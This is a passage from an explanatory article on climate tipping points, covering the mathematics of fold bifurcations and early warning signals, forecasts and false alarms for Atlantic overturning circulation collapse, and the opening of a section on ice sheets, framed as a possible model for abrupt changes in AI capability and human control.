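# Climate tipping points as a model for abrupt changes in AI capability and control

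## What a tipping point is and how its approach might be detected

A tipping point is a threshold at which a small further change moves a system from one stable state to another. Climate scientists use the term for large parts of the Earth system that may have such a threshold, including the polar ice sheets, the Amazon rainforest and the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm surface water north and cold deep water south. They have also proposed statistical signals that might reveal a threshold before the system crosses it. Abrupt change is also a concern in artificial intelligence (AI), both in what AI systems can do and in whether people can still correct or stop them. Whether the climate methods can anticipate these changes too, or offer only an analogy, depends largely on mathematics, because a neural network does not physically resemble an ice sheet.

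### Feedback, stable states and hysteresis

A shallow lake in farming country is a convenient example. The state variable is the clarity of the water, which sums up the lake's condition. The nutrient load, set by fertiliser washing off the fields, changes slowly and from outside the lake, so it is the control parameter. At a low load the water is clear, and plants on the bottom hold the sediment in place and compete with algae for nutrients. As the load rises, algae cloud the water, less light reaches the plants, and some of them die. The surviving plants hold back the algae less well, dead algae enrich the sediment, and the water clouds further. This loop is a positive feedback, meaning that a change brings about more of the same change. *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, by Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, describes several such loops in lakes.

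Positive feedback is common and usually harmless. Abrams and colleagues measure its strength by the loop gain g, the factor by which a change grows or shrinks on each pass around the loop. With g = 0.5, one unit of change produces another half unit, then a quarter, and the total settles at two units. With g = 0.9, it settles at ten. The total has no limit only when g reaches 1, and the change then keeps growing on its own until some other process stops it.

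Feedback that strong gives the lake two alternative stable states, clear and turbid, at the same nutrient load. The lake's history determines which state it is in. A clear lake stays clear as the load slowly rises, then turns turbid at a threshold. Cutting the load to just below that threshold does not clear the water, because the plants are gone and loose sediment blocks the light. The load has to fall much further before the plants return. This need to reverse the control parameter well past the threshold before the old state comes back is called hysteresis.

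Researchers disagree about what the definition of a tipping point should include. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the climate scientist Timothy Lenton and coauthors defined it as a critical value of a control parameter beyond which a tiny further change alters the system by at least a given amount within a given time. A steep but fully reversible change would qualify. *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points* (Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, which requires alternative stable states and ties tipping to positive feedback and hysteresis. It therefore excludes Arctic summer sea ice, whose area falls roughly in line with global temperature. Abrams and colleagues also require a sharp threshold, so they exclude the spread of smartphones, despite its strong network feedbacks and lock-in.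 The strict definition is better for judging warnings, because people need much less warning of an abrupt change they can easily undo.

The threshold is also rarely a single number. Abrams and colleagues note that the Amazon forest might survive losing half its area under one combination of temperature, rainfall and fire, but collapse after losing a fifth under another. A model with one control parameter holds the other conditions constant.

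### The fold equation

The standard mathematical tipping point is the fold bifurcation, where a stable state meets an unstable one and both vanish. One short equation captures it:

dx = −(x² + m)dt + s dW

Here x is the state variable, m is the control parameter and dt is a short time step. The last term represents random disturbances, such as weather, and s sets their strength. *Predicting tipping points* (Lohmann, 2026) uses the equation in this form, and *Early-warning indicators in the dynamic regime* (Ritchie and Sieber, 2016) uses its mirror image.

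Without the noise, x stays constant wherever x² + m = 0. When m is negative, this happens at two values, √(−m) and −√(−m). The first is a stable equilibrium, because the right-hand side is negative slightly above it and positive slightly below it, so x moves back towards it from either side. The second is unstable, because x moves away from it on both sides. If a disturbance pushes x below this second value, x keeps falling and does not return. As m rises towards zero, the two equilibria move closer together until they merge at m = 0, and there is no equilibrium when m is positive.

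Now suppose a disturbance shifts x by a small distance y from the stable state. Putting x = √(−m) + y into the equation gives dy/dt = −2√(−m)·y − y². For small y the squared term hardly matters, and the disturbance dies away as exp(−kt), with

k = 2√(−m).

This k is the recovery rate. It falls to zero as m approaches zero, and that fall is critical slowing down.

An experimenter could measure k by nudging the system and timing its return, but few people are in a position to nudge an ocean. Natural disturbances do the job instead. Noise adds variance at the rate s² per unit of time, and recovery removes it at the rate 2k times the variance already present. The two balance when the variance equals s²/(2k). If dt now stands for the interval between measurements, a deviation shrinks on average by the factor exp(−k·dt) from one measurement to the next. That factor is also the lag-1 autocorrelation,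 the correlation between each measurement and the following one. With s = 0.01 and dt = 1, the formulas give these values:

| m | Stable state | Recovery rate k | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.000025 |
| −0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| −0.01 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.00025 |

The variance rises tenfold from the top row to the bottom, although the noise stays the same. An early warning signal is a statistic, like this variance, that is used as a sign of critical slowing down. However, most of the rise comes near the threshold. By the middle row, m has covered three quarters of the distance to the threshold, but the recovery rate has only halved and the variance only doubled.

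Estimating the date of the threshold from the recovery rate k requires knowing which type of bifurcation is approaching. For a fold, k² = −4m, so a plot of k² against m is a straight line that reaches zero at the threshold, and an observer who knew how m was changing could extend the line to estimate the date. Lohmann points out that at a Hopf bifurcation, where a steady state gives way to oscillation, the recovery rate itself falls linearly with the control parameter, so the same extrapolation would give the wrong answer. Rietkerk and colleagues conclude that the usual signals provide no absolute distance to a tipping point.

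The formulas are also approximations. They assume that the system responds in proportion to its disturbances and that conditions are fixed, and neither is true of a system nearing a fold. Ritchie and Sieber examined the resulting errors by computing the probability distribution of x as the control parameter drifted from 1 to 0.25 away from the fold over 100 time units. The distribution widened, as expected, and also developed a heavier tail. Much nearer the fold, the approximation breaks down. At m = −0.0001, the formula gives a typical fluctuation of 0.05, but the stable and unstable states are only 0.02 apart.

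A related kind of slowing occurs just past the threshold. In *Critical slowing down in purely elastic 'snap-through' instabilities*, Gomez, Moulton and Vella (2016) bent strips of plastic and steel into arches that flip to another shape once the clamped ends are far enough apart. They set the strips just past the fold, held them in place and let go. The time a strip took to snap grew as the inverse fourth root of its distance from the fold, so a strip sixteen times closer takes about twice as long. In the fold equation, which has no inertia, the time grows faster, as the inverse square root. This delay is one reason a slow system can cross a threshold briefly without tipping.

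The fold equation describes only the neighbourhood of the threshold, so it has no second stable state for x to move to. A cubic term supplies one. Fang and colleagues use dx/dt = −x³ + x + φ, plus noise, where φ is the control parameter. Between φ = −0.385 and φ = 0.385 there are two stable states with an unstable one between them. If φ rises slowly from a low value, the lower state vanishes at 0.385 and x jumps from about −0.58 to about 1.15. Lowering φ back to 0.38 does not reverse the jump, because the upper state persists until φ falls to −0.385. The distance between the two thresholds measures the hysteresis.

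### Tipping by bifurcation, by noise and by rate

A system can leave its stable state without passing through a fold bifurcation. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011) distinguished three mechanisms in *Tipping points in open systems*. In bifurcation-induced tipping, a changing control parameter carries the system to the point where its stable state disappears or loses stability. In noise-induced tipping, a random disturbance pushes the system out of its stable state while that state still exists. In rate-induced tipping, conditions change faster than the system can adjust. Ashwin and colleagues produced all three in one simple model of global temperature. In their rate-induced example, the temperature settled back when conditions shifted with a rate constant of 0.18 per year, but ran away when the constant was 0.19.

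Noise can tip a system well before its stable state vanishes, and the odds depend on the barrier between the stable and the unstable state. In Kramers' formula, a standard result that Ritchie and Sieber also use, the escape rate falls exponentially with the height of the barrier divided by the strength of the noise. At the weak noise level used in the table, escape is practically impossible in every row. If s is raised tenfold to 0.1, the average wait for escape is still around 10¹⁵ time units at m = −0.25, but only about 800 at m = −0.0625, which is nearer the threshold.

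If m stays constant during the wait, the recovery rate, variance and autocorrelation do too, so the measurements just before the jump look like those from any earlier period and give no warning. *Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping* (2016) cites a result of Boettiger and Hastings that records ending in a chance transition may even be more prone to false alarms. If m is drifting towards the fold and noise only makes the jump happen sooner, some slowing of recovery may already be visible before the jump.

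Rate-induced tipping is harder to picture. Ashwin and colleagues give an example that amounts to the fold equation with m fixed at −1, which gives the stable state a recovery rate of 2. The stable and unstable states move together at a steady speed r, with the stable one in front. From anywhere between them, the system can approach the stable state at a speed of at most 1. If r is below 1, the system follows at a fixed distance. If r is above 1, it falls further behind until the unstable state overtakes it, and it tips. The stable state never disappears or weakens, so a recovery rate calculated around it would be 2 throughout.

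Ashwin and colleagues therefore saw no reason to expect the usual signals before noise-induced or rate-induced tipping, and both Rietkerk and colleagues and Abrams and colleagues take the same view. But Ashwin and colleagues accept that some cases may be predictable, such as the sliding example, where an observer moving along with the stable state would see an ordinary fold as r approached 1. *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping* (2015) examined a model in which the speed of the drift varies, and found that variance and autocorrelation did rise, but only some time after the drift had been fastest. The tipping was also delayed. A delayed signal might help someone recognise that tipping is under way, but it is little help in avoiding the burst of change that caused it.

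### Why the signals might carry over

The case for looking beyond the climate goes back to *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, a 2009 review in *Nature* by Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues. They argued that ecosystems, financial markets, the brain and the climate may all show similar symptoms as they approach an abrupt shift, because systems near a critical point behave alike even when their details differ.

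The mathematics behind this is solid. At a fold, the stable and unstable states meet at a point where the graph of the rate of change just touches zero, and close to such a point almost any smooth curve looks like a parabola. Ritchie and Sieber restate the formal result that, if the curvature there is not zero and the control parameter has some direct effect, the system's behaviour near the fold matches that of the fold equation. This holds whatever the system is made of, which is the main reason to expect the signals to transfer to AI. If a neural network in training, a group of AI agents or an institution that supervises them is in a stable state, and a slowly changing condition is carrying it towards a fold, its recovery from small disturbances must slow down. The argument for transfer depends on both of these assumptions, and the theorem does not establish either of them.

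The evidence that Scheffer and colleagues collected varies in strength. In a simulated population under harvest, the standard deviation rose from 0.016 to 0.091 and the correlation between successive states from 0.76 to 0.90 as the harvest approached the level that causes collapse. Controlled experiments with lasers and nerve cells showed critical slowing down directly. An analysis of eight abrupt climate changes in the distant past found rising autocorrelation before each one. In epilepsy, the variance of the brain's electrical activity can increase some minutes before a seizure, but prediction far in advance was still very difficult. The evidence from markets was the least clear. Volatility rises before some crashes and falls before others, and traders who discover a reliable pattern soon remove it by profiting from it.

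Two other signs on their list have different causes. Fluctuations may become lopsided because the pull back towards the stable state is weaker on the side facing the unstable state. If the noise is strong, the system may also flicker between its two stable states before settling in the new one.

The generality of these signals creates what Lohmann calls a "catch-22". Even if an analyst finds rising variance and shows that critical slowing down is the cause, the same slowing could precede a collapse, a minor rearrangement, or some smooth and reversible changes. To tell these apart, the analyst needs a detailed model of the system's possible states, but generic signals were attractive because they seemed to make such a model unnecessary. Scheffer and colleagues had made a fairly modest claim. They wrote that where there is already reason to suspect an abrupt transition, the signals may help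 in judging whether it is becoming more likely, though its timing remains difficult to predict.

### Five conditions for a usable warning

The derivation of the signals and the ways it can fail suggest five conditions for using them. A system that fails some of these conditions may still change abruptly, but there is then little reason to expect variance or autocorrelation to give warning of it.

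1. There is a measurable state that recovers from disturbances. A quantity that only ever grows has no resting value to return to, and so no recovery rate. The choice of quantity matters too. According to Lohmann, slowing in a complex system is confined to a few directions of change, and a perfectly sensible summary of the system's condition can miss it.

2. Feedback is strong enough to create a second stable state. With weaker feedback the response to the control parameter may be steep, but it reverses when the parameter does.

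3. The control parameter drifts slowly compared with recovery. Ashwin and colleagues caution that nothing guarantees this in a given system. Because recovery itself slows to nothing at the fold, any steady drift breaks the condition eventually, and what matters is how early. Lohmann ran 10,000 simulations of the fold equation in which m went from −1 to 1 in 15 time units. Variance and autocorrelation did climb steeply, but only long after m had passed zero. The increase was far smaller when Lohmann estimated it from single records in a moving window, which is how an analyst has to treat a system that exists only once.

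4. There is a long record of constant quality. Take the top two rows of the table, where the autocorrelation goes from 0.14 to 0.37. With 50 measurements at each stage, the sampling error of the difference is about 0.19, nearly as large as the difference of 0.23 itself. With 500 measurements it is about 0.06. Changes in how people measure can also imitate the signal. Rietkerk and colleagues produced significant trends in variance and autocorrelation from pure noise, simply by letting the number of observations grow over time.

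5. There are past transitions to test on. Lakes and rangelands tip often enough for ecologists to learn where the thresholds lie and whether the signals preceded them. Scheffer and colleagues contrast these with the climate and the ocean circulation, which are one of a kind. Lohmann describes the prediction of climate tipping under human influence as a "zero-shot" problem, one with no earlier instances on which to check the method, and argues that it therefore needs a very strong theoretical basis first.

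## The Atlantic overturning circulation

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) delivers about 10¹⁵ watts of heat to the northern Atlantic, according to the climate science blog RealClimate (2025). The Gulf Stream is part of the AMOC, although Carbon Brief notes that winds mainly drive that current. Oceanographers measure the AMOC's strength in sverdrups (Sv), where 1 Sv is a million cubic metres of water per second.

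### The salt feedback

Cold and salt both make seawater denser. Surface water flowing north loses heat to the air, and by the time it reaches the seas around Greenland it is cold and still salty enough to sink. The sunken water flows south, and more surface water moves in to replace it.

When melting ice or heavier rain adds fresh water in the north, the surface water becomes less salty and lighter, so less of it sinks and the circulation slows. The slower circulation brings less salt from the subtropics, which makes the northern water fresher still and reduces sinking further. This salt feedback is opposed by a heat feedback, in which the slower circulation lets the northern water cool and become denser. The salt feedback can be stronger because the atmosphere restores the ocean's surface temperature fairly quickly, while salinity adjusts much more slowly.

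The oceanographer Henry Stommel put this into a small model in 1961. Researchers usually interpret warning signals by analogy with it, according to Lohmann (2025), in *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse*. In a simplified version, the temperature contrast between the subtropics and the north is constant and would by itself drive a flow of strength 1. The salinity contrast S opposes it, which leaves a flow of 1 − S. Fresh water arriving at a rate F increases the contrast, and the flow reduces it by mixing the two regions:

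dS/dt = F − |1 − S|·S

The vertical bars make the mixing equally effective in either direction of flow. While S is below 1, the water flows in its present direction, and S stays constant when S(1 − S) = F. With F = 0.16, this happens at S = 0.2, a stable state with a flow of 0.8, and at S = 0.8, an unstable state with a flow of 0.2. S(1 − S) is at most 0.25, so once F exceeds that value, neither state exists, and S rises until the flow has weakly reversed, to about −0.2.

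The flow thus falls only from 1 to 0.5 before it collapses. Reducing F back to 0.24 does not restore the flow, because the reversed state persists until F drops to zero. The recovery rate of the strong state is √(1 − 4F), which falls from 0.6 at F = 0.16 to 0.2 at F = 0.24, so critical slowing down precedes the collapse in this model.

It is very uncertain how much fresh water the real circulation could absorb. Lohmann lists simulated collapses at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 Sv of added meltwater, and one at 0.125 Sv in a detailed ocean-only model. If Greenland melted completely under high emissions, the discharge would average 0.07 Sv and peak at 0.16 Sv, according to one estimate. A flow of 0.3 Sv would use up all of Greenland's ice in 290 years. Meltwater alone may therefore not cause a collapse, but warming also weakens the sinking, and nobody knows the threshold for the two together.

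### A forecast for 2057

Instruments have measured the circulation continuously only since 2004. For a longer record, researchers use a "fingerprint", another quantity that should vary with the circulation. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, used monthly sea surface temperatures from 1870 to 2020 in the subpolar gyre, a region of the northern North Atlantic. They removed the seasonal cycle and subtracted the global average anomaly, doubled because warming is stronger at high latitudes. If the remaining series falls, less heat is presumably arriving from the south.

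They assumed that this series follows the fold equation, with extra constants to fit its scale, and that the control parameter stayed constant until some starting date and then moved towards the threshold at a constant rate. This meant they did not have to identify the control parameter. To support the fold assumption, they showed that its square-root curve fits the decline of the circulation in a range of climate models as fresh water slowly increases.

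Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen first calculated the variance and autocorrelation in a moving 50-year window. From windows centred on about 1970 onward, both exceeded the range expected of a stable system. They then fitted the whole equation by maximum likelihood, which finds the parameter values that make the observed record most probable. The fitted control parameter reaches its threshold in 2057. Repeating the estimate on 1,000 simulations of the fitted model gave a 95% confidence interval of 2034 to 2128. Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2023), in *New Physics-Based Early Warning Signal shows AMOC is on Tipping Course*, quote a different interval, 2025 to 2095, for the same forecast.

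Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen also calculated when a warning is possible. Far from the threshold, the variance has changed too little to detect. Very close to it, a random disturbance will probably tip the system first. In their fitted model, the approach takes 110 years, and 50 years of data are enough to detect the rising variance from about 47 years before the threshold. By about 16 years before it, the average wait for a chance collapse is less than 50 years. A rise in autocorrelation is harder to detect, requiring about 75 years of data at the point where 50 are enough for variance. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen describe the conditions for a warning as "marginally fulfilled".

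The confidence interval covers uncertainty about the parameters if the equation is right. It doesn't account for the possibility that the fingerprint partly reflects something other than the circulation, that the control parameter speeds up or slows down, or that the ocean has no fold ahead of it. Lohmann, in the prediction paper used in the previous section, makes the same objection to likelihood fits in general, which avoid the moving window but hide the large uncertainty in the choice of model.

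### Matching the observed signals to a climate model

Complex climate models mostly show the circulation weakening this century without collapsing abruptly. If it is losing stability now, the models should show that too. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (Shin, Oh and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs of this in observations and models, focusing on the eastern subpolar North Atlantic, where much of the deep water forms. Autocorrelation there has risen in recent decades in four sea surface temperature datasets. It also rises in the climate model CESM2, based on 50 runs with different starting conditions. Having many runs made it possible to subtract the average response to greenhouse gases and keep only the fluctuations, which is impossible with the single history of the real ocean.

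The signal emerged in the 1990s in the observations but not until the 2040s in the model. Shin and colleagues explain this difference with a physical measure of stability, the net amount of fresh water that the overturning brings into the Atlantic. If the amount is positive, a weaker circulation brings in less fresh water, so the basin becomes saltier, which counteracts the weakening. If it is negative, the overturning removes fresh water, so weakening it makes the basin fresher.

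In the 1990s this measure was about 0.1 Sv in a reconstruction based on observations, but 0.22 Sv in the model. The model's value does not fall to the real ocean's level in about 2000 until around 2050, roughly when the model's autocorrelation begins to rise. This suggests that the model's circulation is too stable and that the rise in autocorrelation, its warning sign, comes half a century late. The measure is now close to zero in the real ocean. In the model, after it turns negative, the upper water of the Nordic Seas loses density abruptly, in places more than six times as fast as before.

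This is better evidence than a rising statistic alone, because it links the statistic to the feedback that is supposed to cause the collapse. But both quantities drift in one direction, so a single time shift can line them up fairly easily, and the model comparison covers only one family of models. The observed signal also emerges in the decade when, as Shin and colleagues note, measurements were becoming more accurate and complete. They give no date for a collapse and warn against extrapolating such indicators to get one.

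### False signals

Rietkerk and colleagues ran a simple model of the circulation twice, each time with a slowly growing flow of fresh water. The circulation reached a tipping point when the salt feedback was strong, but changed smoothly and reversibly when it was weak. Variance and autocorrelation rose significantly in both runs, and so did a third statistic that estimates the recovery rate while correcting for correlated noise. These statistics alone therefore could not have shown which run was approaching a tipping point.

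Changes in how the ocean was measured can also imitate a warning signal. More accurate thermometers on buoys replaced thermometers in buckets, and the number of measurements grew. One widely used ocean dataset fills cells that have no observations with the average for 1971–2000. The early decades have the most gaps, so their variance is artificially low, and variance appears to increase as real measurements replace the averages.

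Some of these artefacts imitate a genuine signal better than others. In Rietkerk and colleagues' tests on pure noise, interpolating between a growing number of data points raised variance but lowered autocorrelation, while averaging a growing number of series did the reverse. A rise in both, which Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen reported, is therefore harder to attribute to one simple change in coverage. But several changes can overlap, and a third experiment raised both measures using an instrument that registers nothing below a certain level, much as an ice core records melting only on days warm enough for it. A single disturbance can also mislead. In a climate simulation covering the volcanic eruption of 1257, autocorrelation rose significantly over 20% of the Earth's surface and variance over 24%, if each location is tested separately.

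### A simulated collapse

Van Westen and colleagues made the circulation collapse in a complex climate model, an older version of CESM, and then looked for signals of the collapse. They added fresh water to the North Atlantic, increasing the flow from zero by 0.0003 Sv a year for 2,200 years. The circulation weakened gradually until about year 1750. Over the next century it fell from 10 Sv to 2 Sv, while the added flow grew by just 0.03 Sv. Several European cities cooled by 5°C to 15°C.

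Variance and autocorrelation both rose at times over a few centuries, but they declined over the longer approach to the collapse. Van Westen and colleagues also applied Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's method to various 150-year stretches of the simulation, about the length of the real record. One stretch, from about year 1430 to 1560, gave an accurate date for the collapse, but most did not. An analyst with a single 150-year record cannot tell whether the date it gives is accurate.

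Van Westen and colleagues therefore proposed a signal based on the salt feedback itself, which measures how much fresh water the overturning carries across 34°S, near the southern tip of Africa. A negative value means that the overturning removes fresh water from the Atlantic, so a slowdown would leave the basin fresher and weaken the circulation further. In the simulation, this transport fell for centuries and reached its minimum just before the collapse, while its variance rose steadily. With enough data, the team could estimate the timing of the minimum almost 100 years ahead. Reconstructions of the real ocean show that the value is negative and falling, and the team concluded that the circulation is on its way to tipping.

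The rising variance at 34°S suggests that the simulated ocean was losing stability all along and that the usual measurements were taken in the wrong place. But existing reconstructions are too short to show how far away the minimum is. The simulated collapse also needed about 80 times Greenland's present melt, a figure van Westen and colleagues attribute to errors in the model's rainfall. Rietkerk and colleagues add that researchers still need to find out how often the signal appears without a collapse following.

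### Full and partial collapse

Deep water forms in several places, including the Labrador and Irminger seas south of Greenland and the Nordic Seas further east, so sinking might stop in one region and continue in another. Lohmann explored this in the 2025 paper by extending Stommel's model so that one subtropical box of water exchanges heat and salt with two northern boxes. For many parameter values, the extended model has three stable states, with water sinking in both northern boxes, in neither, or in only one.

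Which state follows the present one depends on how the two regions differ. If the box that receives more fresh water is also warmer, the two effects add up, and sinking there can stop first. If it is somewhat colder, the cold partly offsets the fresh water, and the whole circulation can collapse in one step. Critical slowing down occurs before either event. However, measurements of temperature, salinity and flow in the different boxes show different trends and follow the fold equation only very close to each threshold, so a date extrapolated from them depends on which measurement the analyst chooses.

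More elaborate models show the same difficulty. In FAMOUS, one of the models Lohmann reviews, the flow became more variable at some latitudes and more autocorrelated at others before a collapse. In other models, the strength of the circulation showed no warning signs. An analysis of the CESM collapse found that variability fell in about as many places as it rose. Anyone who checks enough locations and variables will find rising variability somewhere.

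Lohmann's 2026 paper recommends that researchers reverse the order of their search, first using realistic models and an understanding of the feedback to work out which quantity should slow down, and only then looking for it in observations. Shin and colleagues' work comes closest to this. Even so, prediction remains "zero-shot" in Lohmann's sense, because no instrument has recorded a collapse.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

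*Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) describes an error in testing the signals on records of the distant past, which seem a natural choice because they contain many abrupt changes. The paper names the error after a courtroom mistake, which confuses the probability that an innocent person matches a description with the very different probability that a person who matches is innocent. In *People v. Collins*, a 1968 California case, a mathematics instructor testified that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description, and the lower court convicted a man who matched. But among 12 million innocent people, odds of 1 in 12 million would still produce one match on average. The state's Supreme Court reversed the verdict.

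The equivalent mistake is to collect systems that are known to have tipped, find that variance rose beforehand, and conclude that rising variance indicates an approaching threshold. Some of those systems may have tipped by chance, with no threshold approaching. To see what records of such chance collapses would look like, Boettiger and Hastings simulated an animal population that recovers from small losses but dies out if it falls below a critical size. They held conditions constant, so there was no slow drift to detect. Of 1,000 simulated populations, 266 still collapsed by chance.

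They then examined only the data just before each of those 266 collapses. Rising variance and autocorrelation appeared more often there than in the full set of simulations. A population that reaches the critical size by chance has to get there quickly, through a series of losses with few gains between them. Successive values in such a run are similar to one another and far from the average, which raises both statistics. The false signal would not have helped a forecaster, because at the time of the forecast the population was still being pulled strongly back to its normal size and would probably have recovered. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), a follow-up paper, extends the point to any unusually large fluctuation, whether or not a collapse follows.

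This weakens one of the better-known results in favour of the signals, that autocorrelation rose before eight abrupt climate changes in the distant past. Analysts chose those eight records because each contained an abrupt change. A fair test would also include similar records without one, and count the false alarms. Laboratory experiments can do this by running many copies of the same system and keeping the results from all of them. For historical data, Boettiger and Hastings found that fitting an explicit model of an approaching fold is a partial remedy. None of their fits to the 266 collapses indicated a drift towards a threshold, though they warn that the bias can still affect such fits. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen later used this approach for the AMOC.

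Rietkerk and colleagues applied the same reasoning to a single signal. A burglary usually sets off a car alarm, but most alarms have another cause. In a made-up example, they took a moderate upward trend in a warning statistic, significant at the usual 5% level, and calculated how probable it was in each version of their simple circulation model. The version with a tipping point was only 0.191 times as likely to produce the trend as the version without. They assumed experts had already judged a tipping point half as likely as no tipping point. The odds of a tipping point are then 0.191 × 0.5 = 0.0955, or a probability of about 9%. A reader who misunderstood the significance test might have put it at 95%. The calculation shows that a statistically significant signal can be evidence against an approaching tipping point, but the inputs were arbitrary and the result doesn't apply to the real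 ocean.

### The 2026 workshop

In June 2026, 61 specialists in oceanography, past climates and dynamical systems met to establish what they agreed on. *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants broadly considered the statistical signals "not yet fit for purpose" in the real world, because the signals are not informative enough without a deeper physical understanding of the system and because false alarms are a serious concern.

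Participants also broadly agreed that the circulation will weaken as greenhouse gases warm the planet, though not on how fast. Direct measurements cover only about 20 years, which is too short to separate a human-caused decline from natural variability. Participants also found the evidence for complete collapses in the past weaker than it once seemed, including for the Younger Dryas, a cold period near the end of the last ice age. The circulation almost certainly changed at such times, but it may not have shut down. If it did not, there are even fewer past collapses on which to test a warning.

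Participants still disagreed on three questions. The most contentious was whether the circulation has weakened since about 1850. The second was whether the patch of the North Atlantic that has resisted warming is a reliable fingerprint of the circulation, since winds, clouds and air pollution also affect its temperature. The answer matters greatly for the forecast of 2057, which uses sea surface temperatures from that part of the ocean. The third was whether realistic emissions could tip the circulation at all. Many participants could accept a second stable state as plausible and still doubt that warming would push the ocean into it.

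MacGilchrist and colleagues also recommend that modellers look for tipping points by raising carbon dioxide (CO2) instead of adding fresh water. As the climate warms, tipping may well begin with the atmosphere, because warmer air takes up less of the ocean's heat and leaves the surface water too light to sink.

### The speed of warming

A group at Utrecht University ran an experiment of this kind. Van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026), in *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, published in *Nature Climate Change*, used the same version of CESM as the earlier collapse study. They raised CO2 from its pre-industrial level to about four times that level at three different speeds:

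| CO2 increase (parts per million per year) | Length of run (years) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,750 | Stable up to 5.5°C of warming |
| 2.5 | 350 | Collapse begins at 2.02°C |
| 5.0 | 175 | Collapse begins at 1.99°C |

Over the past decade the real increase has averaged 2.6 parts per million a year.

In the slow run, the deep ocean had time to warm along with the surface. Both became lighter at about the same rate, so surface water could still sink. More evaporation made the Atlantic saltier, and as sea ice retreated, its melting added less fresh water. The retreat also exposed the Labrador Sea to cold air, and deep mixing began there after about 770 years. The circulation then strengthened by about 3 Sv. In the faster runs, the surface became lighter well before the deep water did. Sinking stopped, fresh water built up in the north, and the salt feedback became dominant.

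Van Westen and colleagues conclude that no single level of warming marks the threshold, which an earlier and widely used estimate had put at 4°C, with a range from 1.4°C to 8°C. They illustrate the effect of the speed of warming with a much simpler model made of five boxes of water. If the freshwater supply is constant and large enough, 5°C of warming over the northern Atlantic destroys the circulation at any speed. They then let the supply shrink by 0.04 Sv for each degree that the northern ocean warms. With this change, the circulation survives the same 5°C of warming at 0.01°C a year but collapses at 0.05°C a year.

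In the box model's fast run, the air warmed before the ocean could reduce its freshwater supply. This carried the system over a fold that it would have avoided at the slower speed, so the position of the fold depended partly on how far the ocean had adjusted. The stable state disappears at a fold, whereas in the textbook case of rate-induced tipping it never does.

The three CO2 runs narrow the critical speed in this model only to between 0.5 and 2.5 parts per million a year. Doubling the speed from 2.5 to 5 hardly changed the temperature at which collapse began. In two standard emissions scenarios, collapse began at 2.78°C in the faster-warming scenario and at 2.19°C in the slower one, the opposite of the order one might expect. Those scenarios also differ in methane and in aerosols, the fine particles that pollution adds to the air, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of speed.

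This was a reviewer's main objection to the first version of the study, which compared the slow run only with such scenarios. According to the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), the reviewer asked for a faster run with CO2 alone and found the case convincing after van Westen and colleagues added the new simulations. Another reviewer noted that the numbers would probably change in a different model, especially one that represents sea ice and deep mixing differently.

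All three runs also began from an unusually sensitive state. Van Westen and colleagues kept 0.45 Sv of extra fresh water flowing into the North Atlantic throughout, close to the 0.5 Sv at which this model's circulation collapses without any warming. They regard this as a correction, because the model is otherwise too stable, but nobody knows whether the correction is the right size. With 0.18 Sv, the circulation recovered in the slower-warming scenario. They avoid calling the event a tipping point because they aren't certain that the collapsed state is permanent. The 2°C figure refers to the onset of the collapse, which they date to when exchanges with the air begin making the northern surface water lighter instead of denser. The flow didn't fall below 5 Sv until about a century later.

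They also suggest a critical warming rate of 0.29°C per decade for the real world, close to current projections. The figure comes from assuming that collapse begins at 2.5°C of warming in 2060, which is about one degree warmer than today and three and a half decades away. It is the average warming rate over that period, and no simulation has shown that slightly slower warming would be safe.

Given this result, Van Westen and colleagues now say the indicator at 34°S is valid only when the ocean is close to equilibrium, and not useful under rapid climate change. Salinity differences between the two ends of the Atlantic take too long to adjust. They recommend watching heat and freshwater exchanges at the surface of the northern Atlantic instead. These should respond faster, but they mark the beginning of a collapse, which leaves less time to prevent it.

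### The five conditions

The circulation has a physical state that recovers from disturbances, as the first condition requires, but researchers disagree on which long-running measurement captures it. The second condition, feedback strong enough to create another stable state, holds in Stommel's model and in CESM with enough added fresh water. Workshop participants disagreed on whether it holds in the real ocean under realistic warming.

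The condition of slow drift seems the least likely to hold. In the Utrecht simulations, the ocean kept pace with CO2 when it rose by 0.5 parts per million a year, but not when it rose by 2.5, which is slightly below today's rate. If the real ocean behaves similarly, its fluctuations are already a poor guide to the stability of the equilibrium state it lags behind.

The record is also short. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen needed a 50-year window even under their favourable assumptions, and direct measurements cover less than half of that. Longer records depend on temperature measurements whose quality has changed over time. Evidence of past transitions comes only from natural archives such as ice cores and sediments. Researchers have mostly selected these records because they show abrupt changes, and those changes happened under much slower forcing than today's.

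## The Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets

If the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets both collapsed, sea level would eventually rise by about 10 metres, just over 7 of them from Greenland. Ice sheets respond to warming much more slowly than the Atlantic circulation does, so temperatures can pass an ice sheet's threshold long before most of the ice is lost, and might come back down in time to save the ice sheet.

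### How ice loss reinforces itself

Greenland's ice is up to 3.2 kilometres thick and rests mostly on land above sea level. Its main feedback is the melt-elevation feedback, which occurs because air is colder higher up. Once melting outpaces snowfall, the surface sinks into warmer air. *Overshooting the critical threshold for the Greenland ice sheet* (Bochow, Poltronieri and colleagues, 2023) uses a difference of 6°C per kilometre in one of its two models. At that rate, a surface that sinks 500 metres warms by about 3°C, in addition to the warming that started the melting, so it melts faster and sinks further. Darkening strengthens this feedback, because melting ice and bare ground absorb more sunlight than fresh snow.

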